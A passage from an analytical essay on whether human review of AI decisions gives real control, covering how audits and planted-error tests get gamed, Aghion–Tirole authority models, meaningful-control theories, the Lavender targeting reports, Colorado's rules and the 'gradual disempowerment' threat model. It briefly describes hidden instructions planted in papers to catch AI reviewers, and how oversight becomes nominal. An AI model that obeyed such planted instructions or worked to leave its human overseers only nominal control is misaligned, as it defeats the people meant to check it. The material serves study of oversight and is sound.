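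The choice matters just as much when a firm plants its own errors. Suppose officers catch 95% of obvious errors, such as a living claimant recorded as dead, but only 25% of buried ones, such as an overlooked compensation letter. If a fifth of real errors are obvious, officers catch 39% of real errors. If the firm makes four-fifths of its planted errors obvious, the same officers score 81%, even if every planted file is realistic and every answer is honest.

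Meeting a standard can still cause harm that the standard doesn't measure, a problem Coglianese calls tunnel vision. His article in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, describes medicine bottles that met a standard for resisting children but were also hard for adults to open, so some adults left them open. Similarly, officers judged only on catching wrongful refusals might set aside every doubtful file and leave claimants waiting for months.

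Carry-over is still possible. The Volkswagen fraud came to light after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road. That test worked because it measured ordinary driving, which is what the limit was supposed to control. The more closely a test of officers resembles their ordinary work, the more likely the third premise is to be true, but the test also tends to cost more.

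### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect in 1993. Builders could use "alternative solutions" if comparisons, tests or expert advice showed that these met the code. From the mid-1990s, many new houses had no eaves, and their timber frames were often untreated. There was commonly no drainage cavity behind the cladding, so rain that got in couldn't get out. A 2009 report for the government estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes had the problem, with a consensus figure of 42,000. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* gives the cost of repairing those 42,000 as NZ$11.3 billion. The NZ Herald reports a later estimate by Peter Dyer of at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion.

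The new code was only part of the cause. *Weathertight homes*, from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), calls the episode a "perfect storm" in which the change of rules was one factor among several. Layton adds that the repair bill isn't the net cost of the change, which could conceivably have done more good than harm overall. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today goes further and argues that no leaky building ever complied with the performance code, which would mean that the fault lay in the checking rather than the standard.

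That defence may be right about the code, but it weakens the premise that an inspector can feasibly carry out the test. An inspector could have checked for a drainage cavity in minutes, but nobody can observe on the day of approval whether a house will stay dry for 20 years. Once houses began to leak, news of the failures was slow to reach anyone who could change the rules. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes this delay to weak feedback from local authorities and unclear responsibility for spotting failures. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, found accountability gaps under similar regimes in fire safety, food safety and nuclear power.

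In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue that performance standards are likely to work when the government can cheaply measure the result, or something closely correlated with it. Prescribed methods are likely to work when organisations are similar and their technology is stable. If results are expensive to measure and the organisations differ, they see a strong case for requiring each organisation to plan how it will control its own risks. Food companies, for example, have to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. The regulator still has to make sure that companies carry out their plans.

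A law covering every high-risk AI system is close to that last case, because hospitals, banks and welfare agencies have little in common and the technology changes quickly. A ministry writing rules for 50 identical benefits offices is in a better position to prescribe a method, but it could also test outcomes more easily. If an outsider needs half an hour to build each convincing false file, the 62 planted errors for one officer take 31 hours, slightly less than it takes to read a single day's files properly. By comparison, a live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site relied on simulations and staged only some of the attacks. But an employer that uses AI to recommend two dismissals a year could never plant 62 errors without the manager noticing. The fourth premise therefore holds only where there are many similar decisions, which excludes rare decisions even when they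 are serious.

### When courts accept the procedure as proof

If nobody runs a test, a judge has to rely on whatever evidence the organisation presents. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law, which banned discrimination but didn't clearly define compliance. Employers responded by creating visible procedures, such as grievance systems and anti-harassment policies. As these spread, managers and lawyers came to regard them as compliance. Judges then began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated. This is symbolic compliance, and it can succeed in court even if the procedure has no effect.

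In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that the pattern grew over time in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges were most likely to defer in this way when employees had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. In one case from 2000, an employee pointed out that the company's policy required her to report harassment first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged this but said that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

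*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won. Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was about 70% for a procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate, so an unexamined procedure helped employers almost as much as one found adequate. By 1999, more than 35% of district court opinions included at least one procedure accepted without scrutiny.

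The pattern held when Krieger and colleagues compared opinions by the same judge, so it can't be explained by some judges simply favouring employers. They acknowledge that judges may sometimes have decided for the employer first and mentioned the procedure afterwards. Even so, an employer reading these opinions would learn that a weak procedure can be good protection in court.

Judges face a similar problem with "effective oversight", because they can't see whether a reviewer has control. The benefits office could bring an oversight policy, training certificates and proof that an override button exists. Wilson and colleagues observe that the legal meaning of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is not yet clear, so it could come to mean having such evidence. That isn't inevitable, since the Amsterdam Court of Appeal didn't take Uber's account of its reviewers at face value, and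 the ICO didn't take recruiters' accounts at face value either. Krieger and colleagues also cite research showing that some procedures work, chiefly those that set concrete hiring or promotion goals and hold the employer accountable for them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little.

### Making tests harder to game

Unannounced tests can catch officers who are careful only when they expect a test, but only if the tests stay secret. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found, in *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), that airport staff had defeated covert tests of passenger screening between August 2003 and May 2004. They tracked the testers on foot and by surveillance camera, then warned the screeners. The investigation began after a screener complained in writing. In the benefits office, someone in the IT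 department would have to stop planted files from producing real letters and payments, and that person could warn the officers.

Y-12's security contractor partly solved the problem of hand-picked staff by recording where guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise from there. The benefits office could test whoever is on the rota on a randomly chosen day. This would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't prevent hand-picking if the manager knew the day when drawing up the rota.

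Outside test-setters have less reason to plant easy errors, but they charge for their work and need access to claimants' private files to make convincing copies. They may also need an insider to confirm that a test is realistic, and that person can leak it. The Energy Department's inspector general reported another compromise of test materials at Y-12 in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). An official of the site's operating contractor told investigators that the test had gone to the guard force's managers for validation, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*. Testers can be at fault too. The US Government Accountability Office notes in *Aviation Security* that the airport security agency identified deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015.

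The machine learning conference hid instructions for AI systems in the papers to catch reviewers who were secretly using AI. One critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) called this a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched. The hidden instructions identified hundreds of people, but they would probably miss anyone who checked the AI's answer before submitting it. Hidden text in a benefits file would have the same weakness.

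Officers can't recognise a test if the inspector chooses from files they have already signed. Suppose an inspector re-reviews 200 of an officer's signed refusals each month. About ten will be wrong if the officer signs everything unread, and about three if the officer is the conscientious one. At eight minutes a file, the review takes nearly 27 hours, or more than four of the officer's working days. The inspector also has to check some of the overrides, or an officer could pass by paying everyone. The inspector needs to know how often the system is wrong too, because an officer who signs unread will leave few errors if the system makes few.

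Live sampling is the closest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen on the road. It is also the most expensive of these remedies to repeat every month, so an office might use it on a few randomly chosen officers and rely on planted errors for the rest.

### A crude step or a vague clause

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) recommends comparing rules by how they will be enforced. A clause that requires "effective oversight" without naming a test lets the organisation choose its own evidence, and it has every reason to choose the easiest kind to produce that a regulator or court will accept. If a policy document is enough, the clause is easier to fake than a signature requirement. An office with no officer can't meet the signature requirement, but under the vague clause it could argue that a monthly report on the system's accuracy counts as oversight.

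A signature requirement is only slightly harder to fake than a vague outcome clause, because signing takes only eight minutes a day. A caseload limit is much harder to fake. To fake compliance with a limit of 43 refusals a day, the benefits office would have to pay six officers anyway or invent five of them, which a comparison of the signatures with the payroll could expose. A crude step is harder to fake than a vague outcome clause when it uses up the time that real review needs and an outsider can verify it from records that are hard to forge.

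Outcome requirements become harder to fake than procedural ones if a regulator is willing to spend money finding out what reviewers do. The regulator could hold an office to "effective oversight" by re-reviewing its refusals. Six officers who signed everything unread would then fail, even though they had kept within the caseload limit every day.

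## Formal approval and real authority

An officer who signs 240 refusals a day has the right to decide all of them, but may really be deciding only a few. A model from economics gives a way to estimate how many. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a boss and a subordinate who have to choose one project from several. The boss may always overrule the subordinate. The model works like this:

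1. At first the projects look alike, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would want to choose blindly.
2. Both people investigate. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*.
3. An informed subordinate recommends the project that suits the subordinate best.
4. An informed boss picks the project that suits the boss best, whatever the recommendation. An uninformed boss accepts the recommendation.
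5. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The subordinate's choice therefore prevails when the subordinate is informed and the boss isn't:

> Subordinate's real authority = (1 − *E*) × *e*

In the benefits office, the officer is the boss and the AI system is the subordinate. The system always makes a recommendation, so *e* is 1. Suppose the officer learns enough to form an independent view in one file out of ten, so *E* is 0.1. The system's recommendation then determines the outcome in 90% of the files (0.9 × 1). The officer signs all 240 files but decides only 24, including any where the officer checks the recommendation and agrees with it.

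The people who configured the system settle the other 216, though as shorthand one can say that the system does. They may not know that any particular claimant exists.

### How workload lowers *E*

Aghion and Tirole's boss has limited attention, so each extra subordinate makes it more costly to check any of them. The benefits office has a similar limit, since an officer can read only about 43 long files a day in full. If the officer signs the rest unread, the caseload sets the highest possible value of *E*:

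| Files per day | Highest possible *E* | Share the system settles |
|---|---|---|
| **43** | 1.00 | 0% |
| **120** | 0.36 | 64% |
| **240** | 0.18 | 82% |
| **480** | 0.09 | 91% |

The officer's formal authority is the same in every row. If a manager doubles the caseload, the officer's real authority falls by roughly half, even though the job description stays the same.

An officer who gives every file 90 seconds may do worse than the table suggests, because 90 seconds might not be enough to decide any long file independently. Reading 43 files properly would give the officer more real authority than glancing at all 240, but it would leave 197 claimants with no review.

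Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where delay costs money, the boss investigates less when there is less time to benefit from the answer. A boss who trusts the subordinate enough accepts the proposal without checking it.

### When accepting advice makes sense

Accepting a recommendation without checking isn't necessarily a failure. Patients do it when they take a prescribed drug. Aghion and Tirole measure how far the two people's interests coincide with a number, α, which is the share of the best possible benefit that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. The boss's expected benefit, as a share of the best possible, is:

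> *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α

If α is 0.95 in the benefits office, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 95.5%. The officer has little real authority, but most decisions match those a fully informed officer would make. About 11 of the 216 unchecked refusals are wrong. An uninformed officer who overrode some of them at random would reverse about 19 correct decisions for every wrong one corrected.

This also explains why an officer has less reason to check good advice. The benefit of being informed about a file is proportional to 1 − α*e*, which is 0.05 here. If the system's recommendations served the officer's aims only half the time, 1 − α*e* would be 0.5 and the benefit would be ten times as large.

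This defence is weak because it requires the officer to know α. Suppose the ministry quietly changes a setting to save money, and 20% of recommendations become wrong. An officer who still trusts the old figure will sign about 43 unchecked wrongful refusals a day instead of 11. Someone has to keep checking a sample of recommendations to find out whether they are still reliable.

Companies also have reason to leave subordinates with real authority because people work harder on proposals when the boss is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation in their model always overloads its bosses a little, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. That argument doesn't apply to the benefits office, since overruling software doesn't reduce the effort it puts into later proposals.

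The officer's motivation does matter, however. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employer who uses both a human employee and an AI system. As the AI becomes more likely to know the best option, the employee has less reason to find out. In a simple version of their model, the employee's probability of becoming informed is:

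- 1 − β*a* if the employee has the final say;
- 1 − *a* if the AI does.

Here *a* is the probability that the AI knows the best option, and β is how much the employee gains from the AI's choice compared with the employee's own favourite. If β is 0.8 and *a* rises from 50% to 95%, an employee with the final say goes from being informed 60% of the time to 24%, and one without it goes from 50% to 5%. Formal authority is therefore useful even when the reviewer rarely uses it, because it gives the reviewer a reason to become informed, although that reason weakens as the AI improves.

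Athey and colleagues show that an employer might prefer a less reliable AI to keep employees alert. A benefits office could hardly justify that choice to the claimants it wrongly refused. Planting errors for officers to catch might keep them alert with less harm to claimants.

### Influence before the review starts

The model probably overstates the officer's real authority, because an informed boss in the model learns everything about every project, while an officer learns only what the screen shows. Whoever designs the screen and the queue can influence the decision in three ways before the officer opens a file.

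They choose the options the officer sees. If the screen offers only "refuse" and "refer to supervisor", an officer who wants to pay the claimant has to persuade someone else first. They also choose which facts to show. A summary that gives a balance of $12,400 but omits the $5,000 of compensation leads even a careful officer to the wrong answer. Finally, they choose the threshold for recommending refusal. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a day and the system recommends refusing any with a risk score above 80, which produces the 240 files. Lowering the threshold to 70 might produce 400. The officer could still overrule each recommendation, but would have had no say in the change that put 160 more claimants at risk of refusal.

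Selecting files can also help the officer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the features that can improve oversight, because a reviewer with fewer cases can learn more about each. Selection helps if it sends officers the doubtful files, but it makes oversight worse if it hides the system's mistakes. An officer can't tell which kind of selection rule is in use without seeing some of the files it leaves out.

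The people who control the information may have reasons to withhold it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's does better by keeping the boss ignorant, since a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate. A software supplier might have a similar interest if the ministry paid it according to the money saved, though the software itself has none.

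This makes real authority hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates who expect a refusal stop making the proposal. Similarly, if the supplier retrains the software on officers' overrides, the software could stop recommending the refusals that officers used to reverse. Overrides would then fall because the officers had influenced the system, but a manager looking only at the override rate would conclude that they had no influence. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people try to win over. If welfare lawyers have stopped writing to the officers and started writing to the software supplier, the supplier probably has real authority.

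### Two accounts of control and one refused claim

While economists ask whose choice prevails, philosophers have asked what it takes for people to control a system. Two philosophical accounts give different answers about the same office.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend guidance control from one person's mind to a whole arrangement of people and machines. They set two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and would respond differently if they were different. As an example of failure, they describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but its correct answers were based on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, which nobody would accept as a reason.

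The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both can understand what it does and understands that others may hold them responsible for it. The paper describes a weapon that fails this condition because no single person meets both parts. Its programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

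Sterz and colleagues, whose account is the source of the four conditions mentioned earlier, look at the individual overseer. *Causal power* is the power to change the result, and *epistemic access* is enough knowledge to use that power well. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to do harm.

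The claimant's $12,400 includes $5,000 that the savings rule excludes, but the system ignores the exclusion. The officer has 90 seconds and a working override button. The supplier's engineers know about the flaw but assume that officers will catch it. The officers have never heard of it, though they accept that they are responsible. The table applies both accounts to this office, first as it is and then after the supplier has fixed the flaw and a manager who understands the system has agreed to answer for it.

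| Condition | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking** | Fails, because the compensation makes no difference | Met for this kind of claim |
| **Tracing** | Fails, because nobody meets both parts | Met by the manager |
| **Causal power** | Met | Met |
| **Epistemic access** | Fails | Still fails, at 90 seconds a file |
| **Self-control** | Doubtful by the 200th file | Still doubtful |
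| **Fitting intentions** | Met | Met |

On both accounts, the office falls short before the fix. The first suggests changing the software or finding someone to answer for it, while the second suggests giving the officer more time. After the fix, people may control these decisions on the first account, even though the officer contributes nothing, because the software carries out rules that legislators chose. But on the second account, the officer still isn't an effective overseer.

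Each account is partly right. If the software applied the law correctly in every case, claimants would gain little from having an officer recheck its decisions. But the office can show this only for the kinds of cases someone thought to test. An officer with enough time and knowledge might notice a new kind of error when it appears, while the manager responsible for the system might not hear of it for months.

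Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. By the same logic, a minister who wanted eligible people refused could have firm control of a system that refused them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the account doesn't adequately address cases where the relevant reasons don't favour a single choice. The claimant who missed an interview to look after a sick neighbour may be one such case. A system that decides these cases still has to choose, and it isn't clear that its choice tracks anybody's reasons.

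### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons are the hardest case for either account, because the decisions can be fast and deaths are irreversible. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

This requires an outcome, that commanders be able to exercise judgement, but "appropriate" leaves open how much. US officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible, since a missile-defence system that has seconds to react and a drone that searches for hours need different kinds of judgement. That is a fair argument against a single fixed rule, but the phrase specifies nothing an inspector could measure. The U.S. Department of War says the directive also requires a weapon to have shown suitable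 performance under realistic conditions. Such a test can show that the weapon works without showing that the commander's judgement makes any difference.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It might therefore not cover software that only recommends people or buildings to attack, even if officers approve nearly all of the recommendations. The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would go further by requiring appropriate levels of human judgement when the military uses AI to plan attacks. But as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

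At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons since 2024. The May 2025 draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context, combining the American term "judgement" with "control", the term campaigners prefer. That September, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 the number of supporters had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November 2026, the Red Cross asked for stronger wording, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

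On 20 November, states extended the drafting of rules on autonomous weapons to 2028 but did not agree to start negotiating a treaty. They left it to the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

When the human has to act matters more than the choice of noun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two views. On the first, a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. On the second, a commander who follows proper targeting procedures before launching the weapon has enough control, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. They agree with the second view that control can be exercised earlier, but object that following a procedure doesn't ensure that the commander understands the weapon. Before launch, a commander would have to judge, for example,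 whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could shut the weapon down in time. A commander who can't judge these things has formal authority over the launch but little real authority over what follows.

### Twenty seconds a target

A person can also approve every strike and still have little control. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that they said the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. According to six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said this continued even though the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

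The Israeli military disputed this, denying that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their figures. But their account and the military's last point could both be true, because the military was describing what the rules require and the sources were describing what officers did. In the benefits office, too, the rules might require a full review and the officer might have 90 seconds. A log of what analysts opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than either account. The two sides' accounts of what Lavender was for are harder to reconcile.

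If the sources are right, the officers could withhold approval, so they had causal power, but they had almost no epistemic access. Checking that a target is a man catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. It can't distinguish a fighter from a male police officer or from someone who has been given a fighter's old phone. In the economists' terms, *E* was close to zero for nearly every mistake that mattered. One source also said that on days with too few targets, the military lowered the threshold for marking someone and attacked people with lower scores. If so, whoever changed the threshold had more influence over who died than the officer who approved the name.

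Speed makes this worse. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander under fire may have good reason to accept a recommendation at once, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Some defensive systems would be useless if they waited. That argument is harder to make for a list of people to attack in their homes, where the time limit comes mostly from how many targets commanders want.

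### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision is easy to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

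When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the person supervising it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, the first pedestrian to die after being struck by a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software kept misclassifying her. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that the manufacturer had built in. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

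But investigators also found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. The driver did have some control and failed to use it. The case is a crumple zone because of how the blame was divided, given that Uber had designed a job in which a person watches a car that almost never needs help. Tracing is meant to prevent this. As Kozlovski explains, an organisation can't satisfy it just by naming the safety driver as responsible, because the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act.

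Sterz and colleagues' account gives a similar result. By their definition, someone who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control isn't morally responsible for preventing the harm. A benefits officer who had 90 seconds and no warning about excluded payments therefore isn't to blame for missing the compensation, even though their name is on the refusal. This excuse doesn't cover an officer who had time to read the file and didn't bother.

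Holding reviewers responsible may make them pay attention, but Sterz and colleagues note that it can also have the opposite effect. If officers have to write a report each time they override the system, but not when they agree with it, agreeing becomes the safer choice for them.

A fairer rule would make blame depend on real authority. Aghion and Tirole cite legal scholars who would hold company directors more liable if they supervise fewer activities, since they could have known more about each. By that standard, an officer with 43 files a day would bear more blame than one with 240, and whoever set the caseload of 240 would bear the difference. Aghion and Tirole warn that such rules can backfire if organisations split themselves up to avoid liability. A ministry might, for example, pay an outside company to make the decisions.

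### Keeping the powers and losing the influence

The same gap could open across a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could keep their votes, property and offices while losing most of their influence over what happens. No AI system would have to seize power. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
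2. AI systems become able to do more of this work at lower cost, and competition punishes organisations that keep using people.
3. Organisations that need people less have less reason to respond to them.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that depends on AI can use its wealth to shape laws, for example, and those laws can speed up the change.
5. People may eventually be unable to reverse the process, even though nobody has abolished their formal rights.

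The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. On a smaller scale, if a ministry needs 100 officers in the benefits office to reject claims, they can resist an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out, but if it needs only one to sign a machine's decisions, it can quickly replace that officer.

One objection is that handing over decisions isn't a loss if the systems share people's aims. A patient doesn't become powerless by trusting a good doctor, and AI advisers could raise *E* for ordinary people by helping voters understand a budget or spot a minister's false claim. This objection is serious and may be right. But a system can serve the company or ministry that runs it without serving the public, and people who can no longer judge the results will struggle to tell when its aims have stopped matching theirs.

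Another objection is that formal powers still count. Voters could tax AI companies, limit caseloads or require that humans hold certain jobs, and even an unused power can give its holders real control if they are paying attention. This seems a good reason to doubt that a loss of control would be permanent. The objection is weaker for the period before voters notice the loss, especially if they learn about it from those AI systems.

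Critics can also point out that people have handed decisions to experts, markets and bureaucracies for centuries, and that many people gained political influence over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those institutions still depended on human work, so people could strike, resign or refuse. The strength of this reply depends on how completely AI replaces that work, which nobody knows yet. The claim is also hard to test. An office can estimate *E* from its logs and caseloads, but long before AI was involved, political scientists disagreed about how much influence ordinary voters have.

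## Rules that combine required steps with proof of control

A rule can require a step and also require evidence that the step gives people control. The four combinations below differ mainly in who must supply that evidence and when.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It governs automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. An output does so if it affects the outcome and is more than a negligible (*de minimis*) factor. A rejected job applicant would find that hard to prove, because the employer holds the records and only the manager knows how much the output counted. The state's rules therefore presume that the output mattered and let the employer prove otherwise.

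The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two definitions of a negligible output. Under Standard 1, an output was negligible only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it could be negligible if other factors played a significantly larger role. A manager who interviewed a candidate for an hour and glanced at an AI score might therefore fall outside the law under Standard 2 but not under Standard 1.

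Standard 2 was chosen for an interim draft in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main passages.

| | August, Standard 1 | August, Standard 2 | Adopted text, as Staney quotes it |
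|---|---|---|---|
| **The presumption applies if** | The decision-maker saw the output, or data it had screened, and the decision was consistent with it | The same | The employer reviewed a rank, score, classification or recommendation about the person before or during the decision |
| **Evidence against it** | A judgement recorded before the output was available; an output nobody viewed; a decision that departed from it; a documented cut-off applied consistently | Independent review of substantial other information that supports the outcome; authority; understanding of the subject | Independent review of substantial other information; the time reasonably necessary; authority; expertise; a decision that departed from the output |

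The adopted text adds time as a factor, which neither August standard mentioned. It also seems to apply the presumption whether or not the decision matched the output. The employer can now use a mismatch as evidence in its defence.

In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores materially influenced the decision, because the manager saw them. The manager can probably rebut this presumption, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

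If the act applied to the benefits office, the office would have little chance of rebutting the presumption, because its officer sees the word "refuse" and has 90 seconds for a file that takes more than eight minutes to read. Failing to rebut it wouldn't be a violation, but the office would have to explain the system's role to each refused claimant within 30 days and, if a claimant asked, have a person review the decision within 45 days.

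That choice may take less time. If claimants asked for a review as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, the office would get about 28 requests a day, and reading those files would take just under four hours, compared with 33 hours for all 240. The reviews would reach only one or two of the 12 people wrongly refused. Colorado's rule gives firms a reason to keep proof of a real first review but doesn't require one.

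### A second review without AI

The later review has to meet stricter conditions than the first. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, called for a reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the firm had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The ICO's five criteria did not include this independence. The firm also had to keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available and a written justification.

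Under both the August draft and the adopted rules, automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in this review. The ban prevents a second system from repeating the first one's mistake, but it may also rule out useful help. The law students who saw AI recommendations with cited passages were faster and somewhat more accurate than those who worked alone. The ban may also have a gap, because the August notice's definition of this technology excluded tools that only summarise, organise or draft. Under that wording, a reviewer could still rely on a machine-written summary that left out the claimant's $5,000 of compensation.

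A review may not involve the evidence. In one of the August examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms only that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. The benefits claimant with $12,400 would need to mention the compensation when asking for a review. Otherwise a reviewer might confirm the refusal after finding that the system had compared the balance with the limit, as its designers intended.

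### Objections to the Colorado rules

Crenshaw's main complaint was about the October draft, which applied the presumption when the decision matched the output. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer had reached the same answer independently, so the test "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had made the same point in September. The objection has some merit, because even a perfect officer in the benefits office would agree with 228 of the 240 recommendations. But the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the firm can collect that evidence far more easily than the applicant can. The state seems to have dropped the matching test, but not in the way the Chamber wanted, since seeing the output is now enough to trigger the presumption.

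CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that Colorado's threshold was much lower than that of California, whose rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that Colorado's law does cover tools that only guide or assist a decision, and that it has no exemption for small organisations. A low threshold makes sense if the concern is rubber-stamping, since the output of a tool that only "assists" may determine nearly every decision.

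Other groups objected to the cost and the timetable. The lenders' association AFSA (2026) warned that firms might have two months or less to build a review process with qualified staff, access to the primary evidence and adequate records. Technology and banking groups also objected to the timetable at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Firms must offer human review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The August draft presumed that review was commercially reasonable when someone suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a "basic human need". SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the state to limit that phrase to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending.

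On the other side, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel testified at the same hearing. Stronger rules could start with the credit card example, where a firm can comply without anyone considering whether the limit made sense for that customer.

### Whether anyone can enforce the rules yet

According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final on 3 December. A court order may also delay enforcement. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's xAI. SB 26-189 has since replaced that law. According to the law firm Proskauer, the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law "or any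 legislation that may replace or amend" it. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the filing deadline is 17 December.

Staney interprets the suspension as covering the new act. That is plausible given the reference to replacement legislation, although the judge issued the order before the new act existed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state can't penalise or investigate violations that occur before the suspension ends. Firms may therefore have duties from January that nobody can enforce for some time.

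The lawsuit, *xAI v. Weiser*, may have little to do with human review. Gibson's (2026) case summary describes an argument that the old law pressed firms to adjust their systems until different groups got similar results. Even if the new act survives, only the attorney general can enforce it, and firms get 60 days to correct a violation. A firm might therefore keep no evidence of its reviews until there is a complaint.

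### Ben Green's case for proof before deployment

Colorado asks for evidence about decisions a firm has already made, whereas Ben Green would ask for evidence before an agency starts using a system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

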